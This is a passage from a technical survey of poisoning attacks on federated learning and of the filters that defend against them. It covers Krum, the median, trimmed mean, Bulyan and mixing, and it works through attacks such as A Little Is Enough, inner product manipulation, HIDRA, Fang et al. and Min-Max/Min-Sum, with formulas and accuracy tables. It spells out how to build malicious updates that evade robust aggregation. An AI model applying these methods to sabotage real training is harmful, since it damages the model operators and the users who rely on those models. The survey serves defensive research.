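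Bucketing updates in groups of s divides the expected spread of the honest values by s, but it can multiply the malicious share by s, because one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. Buckets of two are safe for the median only if less than a quarter of the clients are malicious, and the proof for Krum requires less than an eighth. With 5 attackers among 17 clients, about 47% of shuffles would put an attacker in five of the nine buckets, so most buckets would be contaminated.

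Nearest neighbour mixing averages each update with its nearest neighbours instead of random ones, so it does not depend on luck. Allouah and colleagues prove that it changes a filter's κ to at most

8m/(n − m) · (κ + 1)

If one client in 100 is malicious, a κ of 3 falls to about 0.3. With 4 attackers among 17, however, the formula gives 9.8, so the proof doesn't show any improvement at all. Yet mixing helped greatly when Allouah and colleagues tested exactly this case on handwritten digits with very uneven data. The table gives each filter's accuracy under whichever of five attacks hurt it most. (The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.)

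| Filter | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

The theory explains the trimmed mean's result especially poorly. The trimmed mean's κ was already of the best possible order, so mixing should have made little difference, but accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Allouah and colleagues suspect that analyzing average cases instead of worst cases would explain this.

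Mixing takes on the order of dn² operations, about as many as Krum. Neither mixing nor bucketing can resolve the disagreement between the eight clients and the two.

### Filtering a million parameters at once

Large models cause a different, computational problem. The median and the trimmed mean miss small shifts that attackers make in every parameter at once, but a filter could find them by checking the direction in which they add up. With a million parameters, shifts of σ (the typical deviation of an honest update in one parameter) add up to 1,000σ in that direction, while honest deviations, if independent, amount to only about σ.

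Filters from robust statistics search for such directions:

1. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, the server averages the updates and stops. The threshold is a multiple of the honest updates' variance, such as 9, so the server needs a rough idea of that variance.
3. Otherwise, the server reduces the weight of the updates that lie far out in that direction and returns to step 1.

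This works because two sets of vectors must have similar averages if they share most of their members and neither varies much in any direction. The error is at most of order √α times the honest updates' largest standard deviation in any direction. This bound does not include the number of parameters, although the standard deviation may depend on it.

Step 1 is slow because standard methods take on the order of d³ operations. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that this step takes 150 seconds for 10,000 parameters on one processor core. With cubic growth, a million parameters would take nearly five years. Practical versions therefore cut each update into pieces of perhaps 1,000 parameters, filter each piece separately, and join the results.

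HIDRA, an attack by Choudhary and colleagues, exploits this. All the attackers send the same vector within each piece. They move it from the honest mean towards zero and beyond, as far as they can without raising the variance above the threshold, so the filter leaves it at full weight. If a fifth of the clients are malicious and the threshold is 9 times the honest variance, they can place the vector 6.9 standard deviations from the honest mean and shift the average by about 1.4 standard deviations. The total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in each piece, so over 1,000 pieces it is √1,000 times as large, or about 44 standard deviations.

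Choudhary and colleagues prove that the error is, in general, of order √(αd), as bad as the known worst case for the median. The theorem assumes the attacker sees every honest update and knows the threshold. In several of their experiments, corrupting a fifth of the updates reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than 5%.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental. They show that, for certain inputs, any filter whose error doesn't depend on d could also find the direction of greatest variance with little extra computation. Such a filter therefore can't be much faster than the best method for finding that direction, but nobody has proved that the best method must be slow. They cite approximate methods that take on the order of n²d operations. With 100 clients and a million parameters, that is about 10¹⁰ operations, which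 an ordinary computer can manage, instead of 10¹⁸. A server with few clients may therefore not need to cut updates into pieces, in which case the theorem about the √d error would not apply to it.

### Fake data and fake updates

The attackers in the eight-against-two example only have to behave like honest clients whose data favour 1, so they can poison their data instead of writing fake updates. Theorists have found that data poisoning and model poisoning have similar worst-case effects on training loss. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* proves that model poisoning can still do more harm on new data, because it can make training less stable, meaning that a single honest example has more effect on the finished model.

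The proof concerns a filter that averages whichever n − m updates vary least. Suppose two honest clients send 1 and −1, so the correct average is 0, and no training data could produce a gradient outside that range. A model poisoner sends 2, which makes 1 and 2 the closest pair, and the filter outputs 1.5. The model poisoner also watches the honest updates, and if a single honest training example changes, it sends an enormous number instead. The filter drops that number, and the output returns to about 0. Changing one example has therefore changed the output by about 1.5, and this can happen again in every round. A data poisoner cannot send 2, and it has to choose its data before training starts.

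For convex losses, when m of n clients are malicious, data poisoning adds instability of order m/(n − m). If at least a third of the clients are malicious, model poisoning can add instability of at least order √(m/(n − 2m)). With 49 attackers among 100 clients, these expressions are about 1 and 5. There is no such proof when less than a third of the clients are malicious, but in a simulation of 15 clients, model poisoning did more harm than data poisoning at every number of attackers from one to seven. The simulation used the artificial data from the proof, so it does not show how large the difference would be in an ordinary training run.

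Zero-knowledge proofs could let a client show that its update follows from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. This would restrict model poisoners to data poisoning, but it would not detect poisoned data.

### From gradients to accuracy

These lower bounds don't determine how many percentage points of accuracy a real model will lose, because they concern distances, gradients and losses, which have no fixed relationship to accuracy. Suppose the single parameter in the eight-against-two example were the score above which a model flags a medical scan as abnormal. An error of 0.1 would change the result only for scans that score within 0.1 of the right cutoff, which might be most of the scans or none of them.

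The bounds also describe problems theorists constructed to be as hard as possible. Real data may be much easier, and quantities such as G and B are difficult to measure. Allouah and colleagues call earlier lower bounds for non-IID data "essentially vacuous" and try to bring theory closer to experiments. On a small regression task, their upper bound follows a curve similar to that of the measured errors. But when more than a quarter of the clients are malicious, the bound exceeds the model's loss before training.

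Unlike the proofs, experiments measure accuracy, but only under the attacks that someone tried. In the tests of nearest neighbour mixing, the best combination reached 79% accuracy in its worst case, 19 points below training without attackers. A sixth attack might have lowered accuracy further. The lower bounds do not establish how many of those 19 points a better filter could recover.

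## Simulated attacks that hide within the normal spread of updates

Early tests of update filters used attacks that were easy to spot. To test Krum, for example, Blanchard and colleagues had the attackers reverse the honest gradient and multiply it by a large number, and Krum rejected the result. Two papers from early 2019 simulated attackers whose updates stayed within or close to the range of values that honest clients send. These attackers did serious damage, and some filters made the damage worse.

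### A small push on every parameter

*A Little Is Enough*, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, relies on the fact that honest updates differ even when the clients' data are IID, because each client trains on different examples. In each round, the malicious clients do the following:

1. They train on their own data as honest clients would and share the resulting updates with each other.
2. For each coordinate j, they compute the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of those updates.
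3. They all send the same update, which is μⱼ + zσⱼ in every coordinate j.

The attackers push every parameter the same way in every round, so the pushes add up. They don't work out which direction would raise the model's error, and they don't need to see the honest updates or know which filter the server uses.

The number z sets the size of the push. The attackers want their own value to be the median, so a majority of the clients must lie at that value or beyond it. The attackers make up m of that majority, and the rest must be honest clients who happen to lie even further out. The number of these they need is

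s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

where the brackets mean rounding down. They then take the largest z for which

φ(z) < (n − s)/n

Here φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Two examples with 50 clients show how much z depends on the number of attackers:

- With 24 malicious clients, s is 26 − 24 = 2. The fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, so z is 1.75.
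- With 10 malicious clients, s is 26 − 10 = 16. The fraction is 34/50 = 0.68, so z is about 0.47.

Both values of z are too large, because the s clients must come from the n − m honest ones. In the second example, only about 13 of the 40 honest clients will lie more than 0.47σ above the mean, and the attackers need 16. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula with the fraction (n − m − s)/(n − m) instead, which lowers z to about 1.43 and 0.25.

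The formula is designed for the median, but the same updates can get past Krum. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ², and between a malicious update and an honest one it is about (1 + z²)dσ². At z = 1 these are equal, but the malicious updates are identical to each other. With 10 attackers among 51 clients, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. A malicious update has 9 copies at distance zero and 30 honest neighbours, so its score is about 60dσ². An honest update's score is about 78dσ². Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so it picks a malicious one.

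### Tests with 51 clients

Baruch and colleagues simulated 51 clients and split two standard datasets evenly among them. They used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photos in ten classes. Their networks had almost 80,000 parameters for MNIST and about a million for CIFAR-10.

They first measured how large a push has to be to do harm. For this they had every client shift its update, with no filter on the server:

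| Shift in every coordinate | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

The photos are harder to classify, so honest clients disagree more about them and σ is larger. The same z therefore does more damage.

In the main test on CIFAR-10, 20% of the clients were malicious and z was 1. Baruch and colleagues report accuracy drops of 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under a plain average. These must be relative drops, since a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points. The table converts them.

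| Rule | Relative drop | Accuracy left | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% | 17 points |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% | 27 points |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | 31 points |
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 39 points |

Krum's result supports this reading. If Krum picks a malicious update in every round, the model should be about as accurate as when every client shifts by 1σ, and the two accuracies are 20% and 20.9%. An attack on Krum needs only one malicious update to pass, and Krum's accuracy fell by a third even when 5% of the clients were malicious.

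The attackers in this test shifted their updates by 1σ, which is more than their own formula allows. For 10 malicious clients among 51, the formula gives a z of 0.49, or 0.28 in the corrected version. The results therefore show that a 1σ shift passes these filters and does harm, but not that the formula gives a good z.

### Why the filters did worse than averaging

Plain averaging reduces the shift that malicious updates cause. With 10 attackers among 51 clients and z = 1, the average moves by 10/51 of σ, or about 0.2σ. A filter that discards honest updates and keeps malicious ones reduces the shift less. Krum outputs a single update, so when it selects a malicious one, the model moves by the full 1σ.

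This experiment used a variant of the trimmed mean that averages the n − 2m values closest to the median. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the ten identical malicious values shift the median about 0.3σ towards them. The trimmed mean then keeps most or all of the malicious values and drops honest values from the opposite side, so its output moves by nearly 0.5σ.

Bulyan concentrates malicious updates in two steps. In a test on MNIST with 12 attackers, its first step kept 27 of the 51 updates. If those included all 12 malicious updates, the malicious share rose from 24% to 44%. The second step averages only the three values closest to the median, all of which are malicious if the median is.

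Later experiments also found that filters can increase the damage from a small shift in the updates. *XFED* (2026) compares attacks on a classification task with 100 clients, where the attack from *A Little Is Enough* caused a loss of 7.7 points under a plain average, but 14.9 under the median, 14.8 under the trimmed mean and 13.6 under Multi-Krum. On a second task, the losses were smaller, but the average again lost less (5.0 points) than the three filters (6.9 to 8.0). However, two newer filters kept the loss below 4 points on the first task.

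Averaging is still unsafe, because a single client can set the average to any value. In the first *XFED* task, a different attack, by Fang and colleagues, lowered accuracy by 74 points under a plain average, leaving almost none, but by only 7 under the median. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know whether the server uses a filter can combine the two approaches, with one malicious client sending an enormous update while the others stay within the normal spread. The enormous update ruins an average, and if a filter removes it, the others still get through.

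### Combined updates that point uphill

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, begin with the direction of the combined update. Most guarantees limit how far a filter's output can be from the honest mean, but a small step lowers the model's error only if it points downhill. The clients here send gradients, which the server subtracts from the model. For the error not to rise on average, the combined gradient must therefore satisfy

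⟨g, output⟩ ≥ 0

where g is the true gradient. The inner product ⟨g, output⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is negative when the angle between them is more than 90°, and the model then moves uphill. Xie and colleagues call an attack that causes this inner product manipulation.

This gets easier late in training, when g is small and an output can be close to the honest mean but still point the wrong way. Krum's guarantee about direction also no longer holds at that stage. Xie and colleagues argue that a bound on distance is not enough, though they do not dispute the earlier theorems.

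In one attack, each attacker sends the mean of the honest updates multiplied by −ε. The best ε depends on the filter, and against the median it should be large. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is then −0.1, which an honest client sent but which has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

How often this works depends heavily on the number of attackers. If 12 of 25 clients are malicious, the median is the lowest of the 13 honest values. For normally distributed gradients, this value is on average 1.67σ below the honest mean, so the sign tends to flip in any coordinate where g is smaller than 1.67σ. With 5 attackers, the median is the eighth lowest of 20 honest values, and the sign tends to flip only where g is smaller than about 0.31σ.

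(Xie and colleagues also state a theorem for the case of 12 attackers in 25 that does not require a normal distribution. It can't hold for very lopsided gradients, though. If honest clients usually send 0 and occasionally a large positive number, no minority of attackers can make the median negative.)

Against Krum, ε should be small, so that the malicious updates lie close to some honest ones as well as to each other. In an example from the paper, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1. Each malicious value has a score of 0.0244 and the lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22.

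Here too, a filter can do worse than no filter. With 14 honest clients, 11 attackers and ε = 0.1, a plain average would be about 0.52 times the honest mean, so training would still reduce the loss, but in steps about half the normal size. If Krum selects a malicious update, the model moves in a direction that increases the loss.

Xie and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, and let training make some progress before the attack began. With 12 attackers, the median failed at both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10. Even with ε = 0, where the attackers send only zeros, training stopped making progress. With 11 attackers, Krum failed when ε was small and at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. This last result explains why Blanchard and colleagues' test missed the problem, since their attackers sent a reversed gradient that was too long to get past Krum. Yin and colleagues'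 attackers flipped labels, which probably puts malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, where they do little to move the median.

The theorem for Krum guarantees that the attack succeeds at ε = 0.1 only if there are more than 884 honest clients, but the attack works in far more cases than the proof covers. However, the tests favored the attackers, who read every honest gradient and made up 44% to 48% of the clients, close to the most that either filter can tolerate.

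### What a successful simulation establishes

Before 2019, most filters relied on the assumption that only outlier updates can do harm. One successful attack without outliers is enough to refute that, as these experiments do. A reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* for the NeurIPS conference wondered whether the result was a tautology, because it amounts to saying that defences fail outside their own assumptions. That objection is too harsh. It was already clear that filters could fail if honest updates varied enough, but not that they vary enough in ordinary training, even on a task as simple as classifying handwritten digits.

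The researchers put the attackers in these simulations, so the results cannot show how common such attackers are. Baruch and colleagues themselves call attacks that only stop a model from learning "not very interesting", since the attacker gains nothing and the server's operator will notice. Another NeurIPS reviewer replied that a company could gain by sabotaging a competitor's training, but also asked whether real systems include untrusted participants.

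*A Little Is Enough* presents its attack as needing only the malicious clients' own data, but the same reviewer also pointed out that the paper doesn't say whether the 12 attackers in its tests were limited to that data. The limit matters when there are few attackers. A mean estimated from ten clients is typically off by about σ/√10, or 0.32σ, in each coordinate, which is more than half the push when z is 0.47. But these errors change from round to round, so they should add up much more slowly than the push.

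The damage varies a great deal between set-ups. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran both attacks against 17 defences and averaged the results:

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner product manipulation | 56.4% | 65.5% |

The first attack had almost no effect on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which it had done the most harm in 2019. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which gave too small a z. Their explanation is consistent with the larger z that Baruch and colleagues used.

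Non-IID data sometimes help attackers hide by widening the normal spread of updates. When each client sent a single gradient per round, average accuracy under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* was 88.7% on IID digits and 31.6% on non-IID digits. But when clients took several training steps per round, the accuracies were 53.1% and 56.8%, so a wider spread does not always mean more damage.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* writes both attacks as the honest mean plus a multiple of some direction. That direction is the reversed standard deviation in one attack and the reversed mean in the other. Each attack therefore depends on a single number, the multiple, and researchers can search for it instead of using the 2019 formula. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), the attackers try six multiples of the standard deviation between −2 and 2,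 and send the update that moves the filter's output furthest from the honest mean. Unlike the original attackers, they need to know the honest updates and the filter.

A server can also reduce the spread of updates. Karimireddy and colleagues repeated both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious for *A Little Is Enough* and 11 for inner product manipulation. They combined client momentum with centred clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from the previous round's combined update. Accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers. The malicious clients stayed the same throughout, as momentum requires, whereas Xie and colleagues picked new ones at random in every round. Özfatura and colleagues later redesigned the attacks to get past centred clipping even when the malicious clients stay the same.

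## Simulated attacks computed by constrained optimisation

The formula in *A Little Is Enough* sets how far the attackers shift their updates without regard to the server's filter, so a larger shift might also pass. An attacker who knows the filter can run a copy of it, try different updates on the copy before each round, and send the most harmful one that passes.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) used constrained optimisation to compute attacks against Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr generalised the method and added two attacks for cases where the attacker doesn't know the filter. Researchers still use both sets of attacks as baselines, for example in *XFED*.

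### One number instead of millions

Let h be the average of the honest updates and F the filter, which turns the n updates of a round into one. The malicious clients choose their updates v₁, …, vₘ so as to

maximise ‖h − F(v₁, …, vₘ, honest updates)‖

For a filter that selects whole updates, such as Krum, attackers usually solve a simpler version of the problem. They move their updates as far from h as they can while the filter still selects them.

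Even this version is hard to solve exactly. With 20 malicious clients and a million parameters, the attackers have 20 million numbers to choose. Programs normally handle that many numbers by following a gradient, but Krum has no useful gradient, because a small change to a malicious update either leaves Krum's choice unchanged or switches it to another client. Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), who mostly study targeted attacks, add in *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* that the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another, since Krum itself searches for the update with the lowest score.

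The attackers therefore fix most of the answer in advance. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's version, every malicious client sends

v = h + γp

where the vector p is the direction of the push and the number γ is its size. The attackers choose p beforehand and search only for γ. They start with a large value and reduce it until the malicious updates pass the filter. Then they move γ up and down in ever smaller steps to find the largest value that passes. If each test halves the remaining range, twenty tests narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. The attack then costs only about twenty runs of the filter per round.

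The search finds only the worst update along the direction p, and an update in another direction may be much worse. A filter that withstands the attack may therefore still be vulnerable.

### Moving parameters the wrong way

Fang and colleagues define harm by direction. Let sⱼ be 1 if parameter j would increase in this round without an attack, and −1 if it would decrease. If U is the combined update without the attack and U′ the one with it, the attackers maximise the directed deviation

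s₁(U₁ − U′₁) + s₂(U₂ − U′₂) + … + s_d(U_d − U′_d)

This is large when the attack moves many parameters the opposite way from where training would have taken them.

Against Krum, the malicious clients all send nearly the same update, −λs, which moves every parameter by the same amount λ in the wrong direction. The attack succeeds if Krum selects any one of these updates, and sending many helps because Krum favours updates with close neighbours. Fang and colleagues make the copies differ slightly, since a server could easily spot identical ones. The attackers want the largest λ at which Krum still selects a malicious update, so Fang and colleagues prove an upper limit on λ, start there, and halve λ until Krum selects one.

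Halving λ can leave it well below the largest value Krum would accept. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the honest updates vary independently with standard deviation σ in each coordinate around a mean close to zero. The upper limit on λ is then about 2.63σ, and Krum would accept any λ up to about 1.28σ. The attackers try 2.63σ, then 1.31σ, then 0.66σ, where they stop with about half the λ they could have used.

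The attack on the trimmed mean and the median can be computed directly, without a search. If a parameter would increase without the attack, every malicious client sends a value just below the lowest honest one. If it would decrease, they send a value just above the highest. Fang and colleagues prove that no other choice gives a larger directed deviation.

This works against the trimmed mean, even though it drops all of the malicious values, because it also drops equally many honest values at the other end, which shifts the average. In the earlier example with seven clients, two malicious values of −10 lowered the trimmed mean to 0.87, compared with an honest mean of 1.02. Two values of 0.6 would have had the same effect and looked almost normal. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the attack shifts the trimmed mean by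 about 0.42σ in every coordinate and the median by about 0.32σ.

The attacks above assume full knowledge, meaning the attackers see every honest update. With partial knowledge, they have only the m updates that honest training on their own clients would produce, which they treat as a sample of what the other clients will send. Against Krum, they use this sample to search for λ. Against the trimmed mean and the median, they use it to estimate each coordinate's mean and standard deviation, then send random values between 3 and 4 standard deviations from the mean. With 80 honest clients, a value 3 standard deviations from the mean lies beyond all the honest ones about 90% of the time.

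The attackers also have to guess which way each parameter would have moved. In a test on MNIST using the trimmed mean, they guessed correctly for 72% of the parameters with 50 clients and 76% with 100.

### Error rates with 20 attackers among 100 clients

Fang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of which were malicious and attacked in every round. For MNIST, they divided the clients into ten groups, one for each digit, and assigned half of each digit's examples to that digit's group, which made the data moderately non-IID. Honest clients took one training step per round. The researchers set the server's filter using the true number of malicious clients, which favours the defence.

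The table shows the error rates of a small neural network on MNIST, averaged over 50 runs.

| Filter | No attack | Label flipping | Fang, partial knowledge | Fang, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Label flipping had no effect on Krum, but the optimised attack made the model wrong three times out of four, even when the attackers saw only their own data. Krum was also the most vulnerable filter on two of the other three datasets, probably because it outputs a single client's update, while the trimmed mean and the median combine updates from many clients. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photos in ten classes, Krum's error rate rose from 16% to 90%, the rate expected from random guessing.

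Fang and colleagues also had malicious clients send random values drawn from the same distribution as the honest clients' values. This had almost no effect on MNIST, so malicious updates have to push in a harmful direction as well as look normal.

A more sophisticated form of data poisoning did little better than label flipping. Fang and colleagues ran a graphics card for ten days to produce 240 poisoned examples for a simple MNIST classifier. When they trained the classifier centrally, the examples raised its error rate from 10% to 16%. In federated learning, the examples raised it by at most two percentage points under Krum and one under the trimmed mean or the median. The model poisoning attack with partial knowledge raised the error rate under Krum from 23% to 85% on the same task.

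The error rates in the table are those of the final model. Some operators keep the best model from any round instead, and Fang and colleagues describe this as only slightly more secure. That is true for Krum, where the error rate under the partial-knowledge attack was still 69%. Under the median, however, it was 11% instead of 28%. The attack had apparently damaged a model that was fairly good at some point, and an operator with a backup would have lost only five points of accuracy. (The comparison flatters the operator a little, since Fang and colleagues picked the best model using the test data.)

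They also tested logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss, because the theorems about these filters cover its error rate. Attackers with full knowledge raised the error rate from 12% to 52% under the trimmed mean. This shows how little protection the theorems guarantee in practice, though it does not refute them, because they leave out constant factors and assume IID data.

The attacks are much less effective against a filter they were not designed for. On the same classifier, the attack designed for Krum raised the error rate under the trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%. The trimmed-mean attack had no effect on Krum because it puts every coordinate at least 3σ from the mean. This makes the squared distance from a malicious update to an honest one at least 10dσ², compared with about 2dσ² between two honest updates.

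### Tailoring the push to a known filter

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try three directions for p:

- The reversed mean is −h, scaled to length 1.
- The reversed standard deviation pushes each coordinate down in proportion to how much honest updates vary there.
- The reversed sign pushes every coordinate by the same amount, against the sign of h.

How the attackers choose γ depends on the filter. For Krum, they use the largest γ at which it selects a malicious update. For Multi-Krum and Bulyan, they use the largest γ at which the filter selects all m malicious updates. For the trimmed mean and the median, they use the γ that moves the output furthest from h.

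The rule for Multi-Krum is a reasonable guess rather than an optimum, since pushing the malicious updates further might do more harm even if the filter removed some of them.

To choose among the three directions, an attacker with 20 clients can use their clean data to simulate a small system of 20 honest and 4 malicious clients, train a model with each direction, and see which does the most damage. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, the direction that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most in the full system. The best direction depends on the task. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the reversed standard deviation lowered the model's accuracy by 36.8 points, while the other two directions lowered it by only 14.2 and 16.3. On MNIST, the reversed sign was best.

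### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An operator may keep the filter secret, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed two attacks that require no knowledge of it. Many filters discard updates that lie far from the others. The attackers therefore shift their update as far as they can while keeping it about as close to the honest updates as those are to each other.

In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update v may not be further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

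max over i of ‖v − uᵢ‖ ≤ max over i and j of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖

In the Min-Sum attack, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update:

Σᵢ ‖v − uᵢ‖² ≤ max over i of Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

Here i and j run over the honest clients only. In both attacks, v is again h + γp, and the attackers look for the largest γ that satisfies the constraint. All malicious clients then send v. If the attackers cannot see the honest updates, they use updates computed from their own clean data instead.

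Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to the honest updates to the largest such sum for any honest update. Apart from a constant, this sum depends only on an update's distance from the honest mean. The constraint therefore lets the malicious update lie as far from that mean as the most distant honest update does, but no farther.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as stricter than Min-Max, but this depends on how the honest updates are distributed. If they form two clusters on opposite sides of the mean, each at distance r from it, and the attackers push at right angles to the line joining the clusters, Min-Max allows a push of 1.73r and Min-Sum only r. If the honest updates scatter independently in all directions, the two limits are almost the same.

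### Why distance leaves so much room

In a large model, a constraint on distance still allows a very large push. If honest updates scatter independently around h, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, an attacker can get past Krum with an error of √d · σ in a single parameter, as the section on proofs explained. The same calculation applies to Min-Max and to a push in any direction. Two honest updates lie about √(2d) · σ apart, so the malicious update may lie up to √d · σ from the honest mean. In a model with a million parameters, the attackers can therefore push by 1,000σ in a direction where honest clients vary by only about σ. A filter that measures only total distance can't detect this push, because the million small random deviations in an honest update add up to about the same distance.

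*A Little Is Enough* also exploits the spread among honest updates, but shifts the malicious update less than Min-Max does. For 10 malicious clients among 50, its formula gives a z of 0.47. Shifting each of a million coordinates by 0.47σ moves the update a total distance of 470σ, a little under half of what Min-Max allows. If the attackers choose the reversed standard deviation as their direction, Min-Max is the same kind of attack with a z of 1.

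An attacker who knows the filter can move malicious updates even further from the mean. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and send identical updates, the Krum score of each malicious update includes nine distances of zero. In the same idealised case, Krum would select a malicious update up to 1.27√d · σ from the mean, 27% further than Min-Max places it.

A push of 1,000σ moves the model by the full 1,000σ only if the filter outputs the malicious update alone, as Krum does. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's version of Multi-Krum averages at most 27 of 50 updates when 10 clients are malicious. If it selects all 10 malicious updates, the average moves by about 370σ. Even without an attack, the average of 40 honest updates has a random error of about 158σ in total, but that error changes direction each round and mostly cancels out over time, while attackers can keep pushing in the same direction.

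Parameters in real updates do not vary independently, and honest clients differ much more in some directions than in others. The general ratio is the honest updates' total spread divided by their spread along the attackers' direction. It is smaller than √d if the attackers push where honest clients differ most, and larger if they push where honest clients mostly agree. In the second case, a filter that checked that direction would detect the push immediately. The defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose in the same paper searches for such directions, and the section on simulated defences covers how well it works.

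### Results on CIFAR-10

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used the image-recognition network AlexNet and 50 clients with IID data, 10 of them malicious. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points when the attackers see all honest updates.

| Filter | Accuracy without attack | Fang | *A Little Is Enough* | Tailored | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 9.9 | 43.6 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
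| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 36.8 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 33.8 | 45.6 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 22.8 | 45.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 20.7 | 40.9 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

The tailored attack did the most damage under every filter. It reduced accuracy to 21.9% with the trimmed mean and to 9.9% with Krum, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. These figures are for the best model from any round, so restoring an earlier model would not have helped the operator. Against Krum, the attack was almost as effective when only 5% of the clients were malicious.

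Attackers who did not know the filter did nearly as well against some of these rules. Under the trimmed mean, Min-Max had an impact of 41.6 points, about 4 less than the tailored attack. Not seeing the honest updates also made little difference. When the attackers had only their own clean data, the tailored attack had an impact of 45.0 points under the trimmed mean, and Min-Max had an impact of 38.7. One would expect this with IID data, because the attackers' own data then resemble everyone else's.

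Knowing the other clients' updates can matter a great deal when the data are non-IID. FEMNIST contains characters handwritten by 3,400 people, and each person is a separate client. Under Krum, the tailored attack's impact on FEMNIST fell from 30.0 points to 2.9 when the attackers could not see the other clients' updates.

### The same shift in different directions

The results for the trimmed mean show that the direction of a push can matter more than its size. The table gives the distance each attack moves the trimmed mean in a typical coordinate when 10 of 50 clients are malicious, assuming honest values follow a normal distribution. For *A Little Is Enough*, it uses z = 0.47, from the original formula.

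| Attack | Direction of the push | Calculated shift | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | The same every round | 0.16σ | 22.8 points |
| Min-Max | The same every round | 0.31σ | 41.6 points |
| Tailored | The same every round | 0.42σ | 45.8 points |
| Fang | Against the honest mean's current signs | 0.42σ | 15.8 points |

Among the attacks that always push in the same direction, larger shifts did more damage. The Fang attack shifts the trimmed mean as far as any attack can, but it did the least damage. This is probably because each round's honest mean is noisy, so its signs keep changing, and the attackers' pushes change direction with them and partly cancel out.

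A test by Fang and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared directed deviation with plain deviation, in which the attackers push each parameter whichever way moves it further, regardless of the direction training was moving it. The direction of the push is close to random between rounds. For logistic regression on MNIST under the trimmed mean, plain deviation left the error rate at 10%, while directed deviation raised it to 52%.

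But changing signs can't explain the whole gap between the two papers' attacks. On MNIST, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack pushed against the signs of the honest mean, as the Fang attack does. Fang and colleagues proved that no attack can shift the trimmed mean further in that direction, so the two should have done about equal damage. Yet the tailored attack had an impact of 11.0 points and the Fang attack only 1.8. Part of the gap may therefore come from how Shejwalkar and Houmansadr programmed the two attacks.

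The Fang attack also did far better in the original experiments. When the attacker had full knowledge, it lowered a neural network's accuracy on MNIST by 17 points under the trimmed mean, or by 12 points if the operator kept the best model. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that Fang and colleagues used artificially non-IID data, which make attacks easier, while their own MNIST clients had IID data. The two groups also used different networks and training methods, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the data.

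### Attacks that failed or helped

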